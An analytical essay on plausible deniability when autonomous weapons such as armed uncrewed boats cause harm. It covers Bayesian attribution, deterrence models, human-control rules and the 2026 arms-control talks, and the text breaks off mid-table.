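# Plausible deniability and uncertain blame when autonomous systems cause harm

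## What is uncertain after an autonomous system does harm

An autonomous system is a machine that, once activated, selects and carries out actions without a further human decision. Armed drones, uncrewed boats, driverless cars and software agents can all work this way, and all sometimes do harm. When they do, outsiders often know little more than that a machine did it. Someone may have ordered the act, or the machine may have failed. The owner is best placed to know, but has a stake in the answer.

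A malfunction plea is an owner's claim that the machine acted against the owner's intention. The owner has plausible deniability if the evidence that others hold does not contradict this claim. This matters most where governments have tried to keep people in charge of machines. A human-control rule is a law, treaty, policy or contract term that requires a person to decide or approve a given kind of act, such as each use of force. A state has less reason to keep such a rule if it can blame the software for a violation. There is also a risk that a state whose software really did fail may be accused of an attack.

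In a hypothetical case, states A and B have agreed that a person must approve every shot an armed uncrewed boat fires. One night, one of A's boats fires on one of B's patrol boats and sinks it. A's government says the boat malfunctioned. B has survivors, radar tracks and some wreckage, but no access to A's software, command messages or operators.

By pleading malfunction, A admits that the boat fired without a person's approval, which the agreement forbids, and denies only that anyone intended it. If A had said that an officer approved the shot, it would have admitted to an attack but not to breaking the approval rule. The malfunction plea could also hide a deliberate breach. A's navy could have switched off the approval step weeks earlier so that the boat would shoot sooner. In that case, nobody chose to sink this patrol boat, but A broke the agreement on purpose. An "order" therefore has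 to include both the command to fire and the decision to remove the approval step.

### Degrees of autonomy, seen from outside

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, describes three kinds of human control. A semi-autonomous machine stops after performing a task and waits for a person's approval before it continues, which keeps the human "in the loop". A supervised machine continues unless a person stops it, with the human "on the loop". With a fully autonomous machine, the human is "out of the loop" because nobody can watch and intervene in time. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, treats autonomy as a spectrum, matches the Pentagon's levels to the same terms, and notes that there is little agreement on what "autonomous weapon" means.

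B's sailors cannot see any of these differences. They see the boat's course, speed and muzzle flash, and it fires the same round whether or not it waited for an officer's approval. A machine can also move between the categories without changing its appearance. Scharre gives the example of a household thermostat, which is fully autonomous while the owner is out and becomes a supervised system when the owner checks it from a phone. An armed boat might leave harbour under remote control and switch to its own program when jamming cuts the link.

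Listening to the radio link would help B only a little. A burst of encrypted traffic just before the shot could be an order to fire, an order to stop or a routine position report. Silence would be equally consistent with a malfunction and with instructions that A's officers loaded before the boat sailed.

Even the statement "a person approved it" can describe very different amounts of human control. Scharre points out that approval is meaningful only if the operator has enough information to judge, and that a supervisor who must take the wheel of a self-driving car at highway speed in dense traffic has only an illusion of control. An officer in A who clicks "confirm" forty times an hour would still meet the literal terms of the agreement with B.

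### Whose machine, and why

After an autonomous system does harm, investigators try to find out whose system it was (source attribution) and why it did the harm (cause attribution). B can do much of the source attribution by itself, from wreckage, markings, radar tracks and the launch site. The best evidence of the cause is in A's computers and the memories of A's staff. There are four possible causes.

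- An order: a person in authority commanded the act, or set the machine up to do it. Governments used deniable go-betweens long before they had robots. The United States landed a force of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 and at first denied its part.
- A malfunction: the machine did something that neither its owner nor its operator intended. Eight American F-22 fighters on their first Pacific deployment lost all their onboard computer systems on crossing the international date line.
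- An operator's error: a person handling the machine made a mistake. In 2009 the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 froze and the autopilot disengaged. The pilots misread an aircraft that was still flying normally and stalled it into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.
- Outside interference: a third party took over or deceived the machine. In 2015 two hackers showed that they could remotely control the transmission, steering and brakes of certain cars on the road.

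The last three examples come from Scharre. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012, attributes failures to causes including human error, malfunctions, degraded communications, software errors and enemy cyber attacks. An order to cause harm is not on the list because it is not a failure, and engineers investigating a failure may never look for one.

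Harm can have several causes at once. On Flight 447, a frozen sensor began the sequence of events and the pilots' mistakes completed it, but Scharre attributes part of the pilots' confusion to poor interfaces and opaque automation. Owners who want to hide that they ordered the harm can look for a real fault to blame, and a complicated machine will usually have one.

B has to act on some belief about the cause, and it can make two mistakes. In a false acquittal, B accepts the malfunction plea although someone in A ordered the sinking. A has then destroyed a patrol boat and only had to apologize, so it can try again, and other states see that the plea works. In a false accusation, B treats the sinking as ordered although the cause was a malfunction, an error or someone else's doing. B may then strike one of A's naval bases, and A's leaders, who did not order the sinking, see an unprovoked attack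 and retaliate. A conflict that grows in this way from an act no leader decided on is called an accidental escalation.

If B demands proof of an order before it responds, it will let guilty parties go, because A holds the proof, but if it treats every sinking as an attack, it will punish accidents. Changing how much proof it requires cannot reduce both errors. Better evidence about the cause would, which is why engagement records are so important. These are the stored data showing when a system used force and which person or program made the decision.

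### Why complex machines fail in unexpected ways

Scharre gives several reasons why such machines often fail unexpectedly, which makes the plea more plausible. To control a machine that nobody is steering, people must be able to predict what it will do in a given environment, including where it will fail, and correct it when it goes wrong. Prediction becomes harder as the machine grows more complex, and correction becomes harder as it operates faster or at a greater distance.

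Large programs inevitably contain some faults. Scharre cites industry figures of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of ordinary code, which rigorous testing has in some cases reduced to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter runs on more than 20 million lines, so even the lowest of those rates would leave more than 2,000 errors.

Other failures come from combinations of working parts, or from a working system meeting a situation that nobody tested. The F-22's software, for example, failed at the International Date Line, which no test had flown it across. As the number of possible states grows, testing every combination becomes impossible in practice. Neural networks, which learn from large sets of examples instead of following written rules, make stranger mistakes. In one experiment, image classifiers that generally recognised objects about as well as people do identified patterns resembling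 static or wavy lines as animals and other objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. It is much harder to guess which harmless pattern of waves a classifier will take for a warship than to imagine a tired sailor mistaking a patrol boat for a smuggler.

Scharre does not call such systems unpredictable, because they behave as expected most of the time, but their operators cannot be sure under what conditions they will stop doing so. B therefore cannot use a long record of good behaviour by A's boats to refute the claim that this boat met conditions that made it fail for the first time. However, identical machines have identical flaws, so a real fault in the boat that fired should also be present in its sister boats. Testing those boats could help expose a false claim of malfunction, but only A can do that unless it lets someone else on board.

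### An early warning

In 2014, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler of the Technical University of Darmstadt recognized that this uncertainty could be used politically. Their paper, *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, set out to show that no computer can always pick the morally right action, even when one exists and the machine has all the information it needs. In its central thought experiment, a guard robot has the complete source code of an engineer's software for a railway switch and must decide whether the code contains a hidden instruction that would send a train into a group of workers.

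The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing founded the theory that shows no program can answer this correctly in every case. Suppose a perfect checker for hidden instructions existed. For any program P, we can write a second program, Q, that takes an input of length n and simulates P for n steps. If P finishes within those steps, Q jumps to the forbidden instruction; otherwise, Q stops. Some input will therefore trigger the forbidden instruction if and only if P eventually halts. The perfect checker would then solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist. The result holds even for programs that, like Q, always finish quickly.

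If the forbidden instruction is "fire without approval", the theorem is relevant to the agreement between A and B. No general-purpose tool could reliably determine from the code, for every armed boat, whether the boat would fire without approval in some situation.

Englert and colleagues expected governments to exploit this. A state whose machine had broken the laws of war, they wrote, could deny responsibility by describing the event as "an unfortunate yet *provably* unavoidable exception". They also asked whether an unidentifiable drone that crosses a border does so by mistake or as a deliberate act of aggression, "and by whom", so both the cause and the source may be uncertain. They rightly called the excuse of unavoidability a misreading of the mathematics. The theorem shows that no checker works on all programs, but it does not show that any particular shot was unavoidable, and it does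 not stop a manufacturer from proving that one particular program is safe. Englert and colleagues wanted the law to require such a proof, in a form that a computer can check, before anyone puts an intelligent machine to use.

The paper's other proposals closely match the two kinds of attribution. For the source, every armed machine would bear a visible distinctive sign and a unique identifier giving its nation, manufacturer and model. For the cause, it would keep an event log like an aircraft's flight recorder and sign each entry with a cryptographic key held in tamper-resistant hardware, so that nobody could rewrite the log afterwards. The concern that governments would try the excuse was a forecast, and the paper contains no data and no estimate of how often it would happen.

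### The human-control rules of December 2026

None of the three best-known rules or rule-making efforts is as strict as the agreement between A and B. The most detailed is the US Department of Defense's internal directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that does not require anyone to approve each shot. It also calls for testing, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* adds that operators must have adequate training and an interface they can readily understand.

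Some weapons must also pass a review by senior officials, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive most of it "in cases of urgent military need". When the Pentagon reissued the directive in 2023, Breaking Defense, a trade publication, could find no programme that had gone through the review. Either none had met the conditions for review or those that did had received waivers, and outsiders could not tell which. Congress has since obtained a partial view. AGORA, a database of AI laws, records a provision on notification of waivers in its entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, but foreign governments have no comparable right.

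On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September, so the 2023 wording may no longer be in force. According to a commentary in Small Wars Journal (2026), the revision might relax the thresholds for human judgment in non-lethal or lower-risk uses. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary a week after the memorandum, worried that a hurried revision would shorten testing and limit commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The Senate Armed Services Committee has moved to put the requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That would make the phrase harder for a president to drop, though no more precise.

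The second rule concerns only nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, and not artificial intelligence, must make the decision to use them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired American lieutenant general, welcomes the agreement but stresses that it is nonbinding, and describes the wider international consensus as one "in principle rather than in practice". He notes that the draft of an American-led declaration on military AI contained a similar commitment, but the published version did not. The Biden-Xi statement provides for no inspections, and it is unclear what inspectors would look at. Shanahan is concerned that software in sensors, intelligence analysis and conventional weapons will shape what leaders believe, so that a person still gives the order but bases it on false information from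 a machine.

The third effort has yet to produce a rule. Since 2014 governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. The convention works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In September 2026 an expert group adopted a report for the convention's review conference. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, cites anonymous sources who say American and Russian diplomats spent the last 15 hours of those talks cutting material from the text, including a requirement that AI weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. That requirement would have mattered to A and B, because a state that has promised to field only predictable and reliable weapons breaks its promise even if its weapon did malfunction, as it claims.

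The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), written for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, describes how the text changed on the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft still included negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) confirms that the member states will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. Countries may propose binding or optional rules (NPR, *Killer robots*, 2026). Until they choose between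 them, the convention contains no specific rule on human control of autonomous weapons that an outsider could check.

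## Formal models of cheating when the cause of an incident is uncertain

A's officers can work out in advance what B will probably believe after a sinking. If an ordered attack would look to B much like an accident, A risks less by ordering one. Economists have studied this kind of problem for decades, mostly in the context of courts and computer hacking, and many of their findings apply to armed boats once a few assumptions are changed. All figures for A and B are illustrative.

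### How strongly a sinking points to an order

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. Suppose B's analysts estimate a 5 per cent chance, in any one patrol season, that someone in A will order a boat to sink one of B's, and a 5 per cent chance that a boat will do so because of a malfunction. One of B's patrol boats then sinks at night. If the wreckage and radar tracks would look the same in either case, B has learned only that one of the two things happened, so the chance that the sinking was ordered is 5 / (5 + 5), or 50 per cent.

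Suppose instead that A's boats malfunction in this way a tenth as often, in 0.5 per cent of seasons. The chance that someone ordered the same sinking is now 5 / (5 + 0.5), or about 91 per cent. B's opinion of A's government and the physical evidence are the same in both cases. If B will strike back only when it is at least three-quarters sure of an order, A's navy can order one sinking and escape punishment only with the less reliable boats.

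An unreliable fleet therefore gives better cover for cheating. A government considering cheating has a reason to leave faults unrepaired and let others hear about them, although those faults can also lead its boats to sink fishing vessels or its own ships. Testing requirements like those in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 matter for deterrence as well as safety, because a state with well-tested boats can less plausibly blame an incident on a malfunction. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes a similar point about inspections. A state with a violation to hide will choose the route on which inspectors are least likely to catch it, so an agreement's overall chance of detecting cheating is roughly that of its weakest part. For A, the equivalent would be to use the boat model with the worst safety record.

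The possibility of operator error or outside interference reduces suspicion further. If an order and a malfunction each have a 5 per cent chance beforehand, and operator error and outside interference 2.5 per cent each, the chance of an order falls to 5 / 15, or a third. Circumstances can raise it again. Suppose the lost patrol boat was guarding a strait through which A sent troops the next morning, and such timing is four times as likely after an order as after a malfunction. If these are the only possible causes and were equally likely beforehand, the chance of an order rises from 50 to 80 per cent. A could avoid this by ordering the sinking on a day when it had nothing to gain, but then it would have no reason to order it.

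A's pleas of malfunction also become less credible when A repeats them. Suppose B thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that A is a cheat. A cheat orders a sinking in 20 per cent of seasons and an honest government never does, so the overall chance of an ordered sinking in a season is 5 per cent, as before. Malfunctions sink a patrol boat in 5 per cent of seasons whether or not A is a cheat. After one sinking, the chance that A is a cheat rises to 62.5 per cent, and the chance that A ordered the sinking is 50 per cent. If another patrol boat sinks the next season, the chance that A is a cheat rises to 89 per cent, and the chance that A ordered the latest sinking is 71 per cent. After a third sinking the season after that, these chances are 98 and 78 per cent.

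B can thus become almost certain that A is cheating without being sure about any one sinking, because even a cheat's boats sometimes fail. B might do better to punish A for the total than to argue over each case, but a reliable total takes years to build, and a government that cares mainly about this year's crisis will discount it. On these figures, about seven seasons without a sinking cancel the suspicion that one sinking caused, so with one season a year, a patient cheat could use the plea about once every eight years.

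A's statements about repairs can shorten this. If A's navy claims to have found and fixed the fault, and B believes that the malfunction rate has fallen to 0.5 per cent a season, the probability that the next sinking was ordered is about 96 per cent. If the navy says it cannot find the fault, B can ask why the other boats are still at sea.

### The gain from cheating

A's decision depends on how much B's uncertainty changes the price of cheating. Let G be A's gain from cheating and L the loss it suffers if B punishes it. Let p be the probability of punishment if A cheats and q the probability if A complies. A can expect G − pL from cheating and −qL from complying, so it does better to comply if

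G ≤ (p − q) × L.

If the penalty is 100 and B punishes a cheating A with a probability of 0.6 and a complying A with a probability of 0.1, B deters any gain from cheating up to 50. If B's officials begin to accept malfunction pleas more readily, those probabilities might fall to 0.3 and 0.05, and B would deter gains only up to 25. If B instead becomes suspicious of everything, it may still punish a cheating A with a probability of 0.6 but punish a complying A with a probability of 0.3. It then deters gains only up to 30, because A has less reason to obey a rule when obeying it brings punishment half as often as breaking it.

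So false acquittals and false accusations both weaken compliance. B can offset either with heavier penalties, but an honest A's expected loss differs greatly between the two cases. In the lenient case, a penalty of 200 again deters gains up to 50, and an honest A expects to lose 0.05 × 200 = 10, the same as originally. In the suspicious case, the penalty would have to be about 167 to deter the same gains, and an honest A would expect to lose 50.

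The formula comes from the economics of legal error, the study of how courts' mistakes change people's reasons to obey the law. Schwartz (1998), in *Legal Error*, credits the version in which a person chooses either to comply or to violate to Ivan Png's 1986 paper on judicial error and to Polinsky and Shavell (1989), in *Legal Error, Litigation, and the Incentive to Obey the Law*. Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012), in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, illustrate Png's result with a fine of 50 dollars. If courts convict half of all offenders, the expected fine is 25 dollars, and anyone who would gain less than that from the crime abstains. If courts also convict one innocent person in ten, staying honest costs 5 dollars on average, so only people who would gain less than 20 dollars abstain. At the margin, one more wrongful conviction turns as many people towards crime as one more wrongful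 acquittal.

Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, accepted this for mistakes about the act, such as a faulty speed camera, but not for mistakes about identity, such as a misread number plate. A driver can be fined for someone else's speeding whether or not he speeds, so the risk raises p and q equally and does not change the difference between them. This distinction closely resembles the one between cause and source attribution. If B mistakes A's malfunction for an order, compliance becomes less attractive to A. If B blames A for a boat sent by a third state, C, A suffers in the same way whether or not it has been obeying the agreement.

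Garoupa and Rizzolli reply that whenever a court convicts the wrong person for a real crime, the culprit goes free. In their example, a 10 per cent risk of mistaken identity cuts an offender's chance of a correct conviction from 0.5 to 0.4, and the threshold is 20 dollars again. Lando had foreseen this effect but thought it small. He estimated that even one wrongful conviction for every ten offences would change a culprit's chance of punishment by about three percentage points, and an innocent person shares the risk of a mistake with a great many others. He made an exception for cases where the offender frames someone. Three navies patrolling one strait are close to that exception, so Garoupa and Rizzolli's view fits A, B and C better.

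A stronger objection to treating the two errors as equal is that people who obey the law generally end up in court less often, as *The Effect of Type-1 Error on Deterrence* (2015) points out. If penalties follow harm and lawful conduct prevents the harm, there is nothing to accuse them of. Similarly, B cannot falsely accuse A over a sinking that never happened. If A's boats malfunction in 0.5 per cent of seasons and nobody else is sinking patrol boats, q cannot exceed 0.005, however suspicious B is. The case with a q of 0.3 requires boats that either malfunction very often or are very easy to confuse with someone else's. For a reliable fleet, false acquittal is the much larger problem.

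False accusations can also reduce the penalty for breaking a human-control rule, since much of that penalty is lost reputation. *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution* argues formally that frequent wrongful convictions make a criminal record less meaningful. Similarly, if governments accuse each other of ordering every drone accident, the accusation will soon carry little shame.

A model in which A only obeys or cheats is also too simple, because A decides how carefully to test its boats and how close to B's patrols to send them. When people can vary their care, fear of a wrongful penalty often makes them more careful than the law requires. A driver who distrusts speed cameras drives well below the limit. Lando's examples include a court that mistakes a low level of care for intent, and B would make the same mistake if it took a badly maintained boat for an attack. Fear of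 that mistake gives A a reason to maintain its boats, unless B's accusations have so little to do with A's conduct that care would not protect A. Schwartz thought the lack of evidence about how often courts err greatly reduced the practical value of this analysis, and anyone who applies it to armed boats has the same difficulty.

### When each suspect affects the others

B's suspicion depends on how often it expects A to cheat, and A's cheating depends on how suspicious B is, but the compliance condition treats B's suspicion as given. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, solved for suspicion and cheating together in a model they built with cyberattacks in mind.

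The model has one defender and several potential attackers. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to strike, and that attacker decides whether to take it. The defender then receives a signal that either points to a particular attacker or shows no attack. The signal can point to an attacker when there was no attack (a false alarm), show no attack when there was one (a detection failure), or point to the wrong attacker (a misidentification). After seeing the signal, the defender decides whom to retaliate against, if anyone.

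Attackers know their own gain from an attack, and each loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender loses a fixed amount from being attacked and recovers part of it by hitting the guilty party, but loses 1 by hitting an innocent one. In equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing plans alone, the two sides follow simple rules:

- An attacker strikes if its gain is larger than the increase in the chance of retaliation that the attack brings. This is the compliance condition with the penalty set at 1.
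- The defender retaliates against a suspect if the benefit of doing so is larger than the probability, by Bayes' rule, that the suspect is innocent.

If B thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that A gave an order, it strikes back only if the benefit is at least half the loss from hitting an innocent A. At 91 per cent, a benefit of 9 per cent of that loss is enough.

The main result is that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others attack more too. If North Korea becomes more aggressive, the defender is readier to blame it for any given attack and less ready to blame anyone else, so other attackers run a smaller risk. According to American officials whom Baliga and colleagues cite, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it hacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves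 Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Baliga applies the same logic to the United States: "anybody can hack us and we would think it's likely Russia".

Baliga and colleagues prove that their model has only one equilibrium, so it doesn't produce the runaway waves of attacks seen in some models of crime, where each additional offence stretches the police further. Suspicion depends on how often each attacker strikes relative to the others. If all of them double their attacks, each is at least as suspect as before and faces at least as much retaliation.

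They also asked whether a defender with better evidence always suffers fewer attacks. Some improvements always help:

- detecting attacks that the defender used to miss, if it can identify the attacker correctly every time
- having fewer false alarms
- getting better at detection in general, where the chance of detecting an attack has no bearing on the chance of identifying the attacker
- missing an attack altogether instead of seeing it but being too unsure of the culprit to retaliate.

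The last item holds because an unattributable attack that the defender detects becomes a possible explanation for other attacks, which lowers suspicion of the other attackers who might have caused the same signal. A defender that was never going to punish the unattributable attack loses no deterrence by missing it.

Two other improvements can make matters worse. One is detecting more attacks without being able to tell who made them. In an invented example, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks. Then it learns to detect them all, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. Iran can no longer be sure enough to retaliate when a signal points to Saudi Arabia, so the Saudis attack more. That makes signals pointing to Israel less reliable too. In the end Iran never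 retaliates, and both countries attack whenever they can.

The other is to look for more certainty than the defender needs. This example has only one possible attacker, so it applies easily to A's boats. Suppose an order to attack leads to a visible sinking three-quarters of the time, and a malfunction causes one a quarter of the time when there is no order. A's gain from attacking is a third of the penalty it suffers if B retaliates, and B is willing to retaliate if an order is at least 50 per cent likely. If A never ordered an attack, B would treat every sinking as an accident, so A could attack freely. But if A always attacked, B would always retaliate, and A would stop. In equilibrium, A attacks at a quarter of its opportunities and B retaliates after two-thirds of sinkings.

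Now B's intelligence service learns to intercept A's order in a third of the ordered sinkings. With an intercept, B always retaliates. Without one, B thinks a malfunction is more likely than before, because a real order might well have been intercepted, and it retaliates after only a third of such sinkings. A now attacks a third of the time instead of a quarter, so B suffers more attacks despite having strictly more information. B could avoid this by ignoring the intercepts, but once it has one it will want to use it. Partial access to A's engagement records could also increase attacks, because B will treat a search that finds no order as evidence of a malfunction.

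Baliga and colleagues show that all attackers attack less often if the defender can bind itself in advance to a plan of retaliation. B might do this by publishing a doctrine and penalising commanders who depart from it. The best plan can call for less retaliation after some signals. Baliga told Kellogg Insight, "When there's a lot of noise, you might actually want to back off." In one example, a defender without a binding plan retaliates half the time after either a weak or a strong signal of attack. With one, it retaliates three-quarters of the time after the strong signal and never after the weak one. That is just enough to deter an attacker with little to gain, and most weak signals are then false alarms. The plan should also focus on the attackers whose behaviour a threat is most likely to change, who need not be the most aggressive.

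*Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) assumes that the alliance has committed in advance to a decision rule for responding. The adversary attacks if the chance of a response is less than its benefit divided by the sum of its benefit and its cost. With a benefit of 50 and a cost of 100, a one-in-three chance of a response is enough to deter it. The compliance condition requires a difference of 0.5 for the same amounts, because under that condition A keeps its gain even after punishment. The alliance model also leaves out false accusations, so an adversary that does not attack faces no risk of a response.

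### Adding the malfunction to the suspects

Baliga and colleagues designed their model for a defender that does not know who attacked, whereas B knows whose boat fired and wants to know whether anyone meant it to. The closest thing to a malfunction in their model is a false alarm, which is the only innocent explanation in the version with one attacker. That version needs several changes to describe A and B properly.

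- A false alarm costs the defender nothing, but a malfunction sinks a real patrol boat. B has reason to want fewer malfunctions, and compensation for them, quite apart from deterring attacks.
- The rate of false alarms is fixed and everyone knows it. A, however, chooses how thoroughly to test its boats, how many to send and in what weather, and B sees these choices poorly.
- A defender that picks the wrong one of several suspects hits a third party. The order and the malfunction have the same owner, so when B wrongly blames an order it hits A after A obeyed the rule, and this reduces A's reward for obeying.
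- Cheating means only one thing in the model. A can cheat by ordering a sinking or by switching off the approval step to let its boats shoot sooner, which makes a sinking more likely without anyone ordering it.
- The attackers cannot talk to the defender. Baliga and colleagues suggest this as an extension and expect each attacker to send only messages that minimise its own risk of retaliation. A guilty A and an innocent A would both plead malfunction, so the plea alone should not change B's mind.

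With these changes, the malfunction becomes an extra suspect that threats cannot deter, so the reasoning about aggressive attackers applies to it. If malfunctions become more common, more of the blame falls on them and A orders more sinkings. The effect can be large. In the one-attacker example without intercepts, A attacks 25 per cent of the time when the malfunction rate is 25 per cent, but only about 6 per cent of the time when it is 5 per cent. At the lower malfunction rate, B also retaliates after 48 per cent of sinkings instead of 67 per cent. Sinkings are then rare unless A orders one, so an order adds more to A's risk of punishment, and less frequent retaliation is enough to deter it.

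The Stuxnet computer worm is a real case of an attack disguised as malfunctions. It disrupted the Iranian nuclear plant at Natanz for more than a year by making centrifuges there fail. Baliga and colleagues recount that the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic sabotage until European security researchers found the worm on computers elsewhere. The attackers therefore did not have to offer an explanation of their own.

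Baliga and colleagues also studied false flags, attacks that one country disguises as another's. An attacker gains most by imitating a country that is already aggressive, or one whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because the defender will readily believe the disguise. By the same logic, if A wanted to fake a malfunction, it would imitate a fault that B already knew about. The fake would also have to convince engineers, who might compare the boat with others of the same model.

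### Punishing every sinking, or only proven orders

B could avoid the question of cause by penalising A for every patrol boat that A's boats sink, whatever the reason. Lawyers call this strict liability. The alternative is a fault-based penalty, which B imposes only when it can prove that A ordered the attack.

Suppose an ordered sinking always succeeds, a malfunction sinks a patrol boat in 5 per cent of seasons, and the penalty is 100. Under a strict rule, B punishes every sinking, so p is 1 and q is 0.05, and the penalty deters gains up to 95. Under a fault-based rule, B punishes only proven orders. If it finds proof one time in five, p is 0.2 and q is zero, so the penalty deters gains only up to 20 and would have to be 475 to match the strict rule. However, the strict rule also punishes an honest A for malfunctions, by an average of 5 a season, which the fault-based rule avoids.

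Under the strict rule, A also gains no cover from unreliable boats. If A cut malfunctions from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent of seasons, it would save 4.5 a season. Under the fault-based rule, the same improvement would save A nothing and remove its excuse. On incentives alone, the strict rule deters ordered attacks better and also encourages A to improve its boats.

A rule that makes A liable for every sinking still requires B to know whose boat it was and who controlled it. It also gives C a reason to hijack one of A's boats or send a copy. Baliga and colleagues discuss a similar proposal by Richard Clarke and Robert Knake, who would hold governments responsible for any cyberattack from their territory, even one they didn't approve. In 1998 the Pentagon at first blamed Iraq for intrusions that came through Abu Dhabi, and sent a strike team there, before it found that three teenagers in San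 Francisco and Israel were responsible. Retaliating on such weak evidence puts innocent parties at risk. As the policy deters more attacks, a larger share of the remaining alarms are false.

That objection is strongest when the penalty is a military strike. Wrongly demanding money does less harm, and B can refund it. But if A pays a fixed amount for each sinking, it can still gain by ordering one that is worth more to it than that amount. B could combine the rules. Suppose A pays 40 for every sinking and another 100 if B proves that A ordered it, which B can again do for one ordered sinking in five. An ordered sinking then costs A 60 on average, while an honest A pays an average of 2 a season for its malfunctions. This deters A from ordering a sinking unless it gains more than 58 from it.

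The combination also has a weakness. Baliga and colleagues find that a defender can lose by acquiring a milder means of retaliation, because it will be tempted to use the milder option in doubtful cases where it would otherwise have used the harsher one. If B settles for 40 after sinkings that it would once have answered with force, A may be less deterred than before. Adding a more destructive option always improves deterrence in their model, but that result does not cover what happens after B uses it.

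Penalizing sinkings does very little to enforce the approval rule. Suppose switching off the approval step raises the chance of an unintended sinking from 5 to 8 per cent a season. Strict penalties of 100 then raise A's expected penalty by only 3 a season, and A's navy might value faster shooting far more than that. Most of the time the breach does no visible harm and B never learns of it. To enforce a human-control rule, B needs a way to check the boats before one of them sinks something.

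### What A admits with each explanation

A's choice of excuse depends on the rules it has accepted. The table shows what A concedes with each explanation under its agreement with B.

| A's explanation | What A admits | What A denies | Does A admit breaking the approval rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer ordered it | A deliberate attack | Nothing | No |
| The machine did it | The boat fired without a person's approval | That anyone meant to sink the patrol boat | Yes |
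| An officer made a mistake | A person approved the wrong target | Any intention to attack B | No |
| Someone hijacked the boat | Poor security | Any part in the shot | Arguable |
| It was not A's boat | Nothing | Everything | No |

If A blames the machine, it admits to unapproved fire to avoid the heavier penalty for an attack. Whether the plea helps A depends on the penalties. Suppose B sets a penalty of 100 for an attack and 20 for unapproved fire, and accepts half of all malfunction pleas. If A admits that it ordered the attack, its penalty is 100. If it pleads malfunction, its penalty is 20 for certain and a further 100 half the time, an average of 70, so the plea still helps. It stops helping only when the penalty for unapproved fire reaches 50, which is B's chance of accepting the plea multiplied by the penalty for an attack.

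The smaller penalty of 20 still helps, because it raises the average loss for an A that orders a sinking and then blames the machine from 50 to 70. An honest A whose boat really does malfunction also loses 70, but only in the 5 per cent of seasons when this happens. After allowing for that, B can deter sinkings that would gain A up to 66.5, instead of 47.5.

Because of the approval rule, A would often do better to blame an officer for misreading the screen than to blame the machine. An officer's mistaken approval breaks neither the approval rule nor any promise not to attack, so if B also believes half of these stories, A's average penalty is 50. But blaming an officer is harder to sustain, because A needs a real officer who will take the blame and keep to the story, and shipmates who will not contradict it.

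A penalty for unapproved fire does not help B tell a true plea from a false one, because an honest A and a lying A lose the same amount. B needs a condition that makes a lying A lose more. It could accept the plea only if A keeps every boat of the same model in port until engineers have found the fault. An A with faulty boats would want to do this anyway, so it might lose 5. A lying A would give up working boats and lose perhaps 30. It would still lie when the alternative is a loss of 100, but it would lose at least 30 for any sinking it ordered. Opening the engagement records to B would work in a similar way.

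This analysis assumes a rule that forbids firing without human approval, but neither Directive 3000.09 nor the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons contains one. If a state may lawfully let its boats choose targets, then saying that a boat fired by itself admits at most to poor testing or bad design, not to breaking a human-control rule, and the penalty of 20 in the example falls to zero.

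## Arguments that uncertainty about the cause raises or lowers the risk of escalation

After the sinking, B's government has to decide whether to strike back, probably before anyone outside A knows why the boat fired. Some writers on crises expect doubt about the cause to make that decision more dangerous. Others think the doubt gives both governments a way to back down.

### The retaliation threshold

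Let P be the probability, on the evidence B has, that someone in A ordered the sinking. Let b be B's benefit from punishing a real attack, mostly by deterring the next one, and c its cost from punishing an innocent A, including any war that follows. If B strikes back, it can expect to gain Pb − (1 − P)c. That is more than zero if

P > c / (b + c).

If b is 1 and c is 3, B should strike back only when the probability that A ordered the sinking is above 75 per cent. On the earlier Bayes figures, B holds back after a sinking by the less reliable fleet (50 per cent) and strikes back after one by the more reliable fleet (91 per cent). About one in eleven of those retaliations hits A when it did not order the sinking.

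B's threshold also determines whether unreliable boats lead to more or fewer mistaken strikes. The table covers a thousand patrol seasons in which A orders 50 sinkings, regardless of what B does.

| B's threshold | A's boats malfunction in 0.5% of seasons | A's boats malfunction in 5% of seasons |
|---|---|---|
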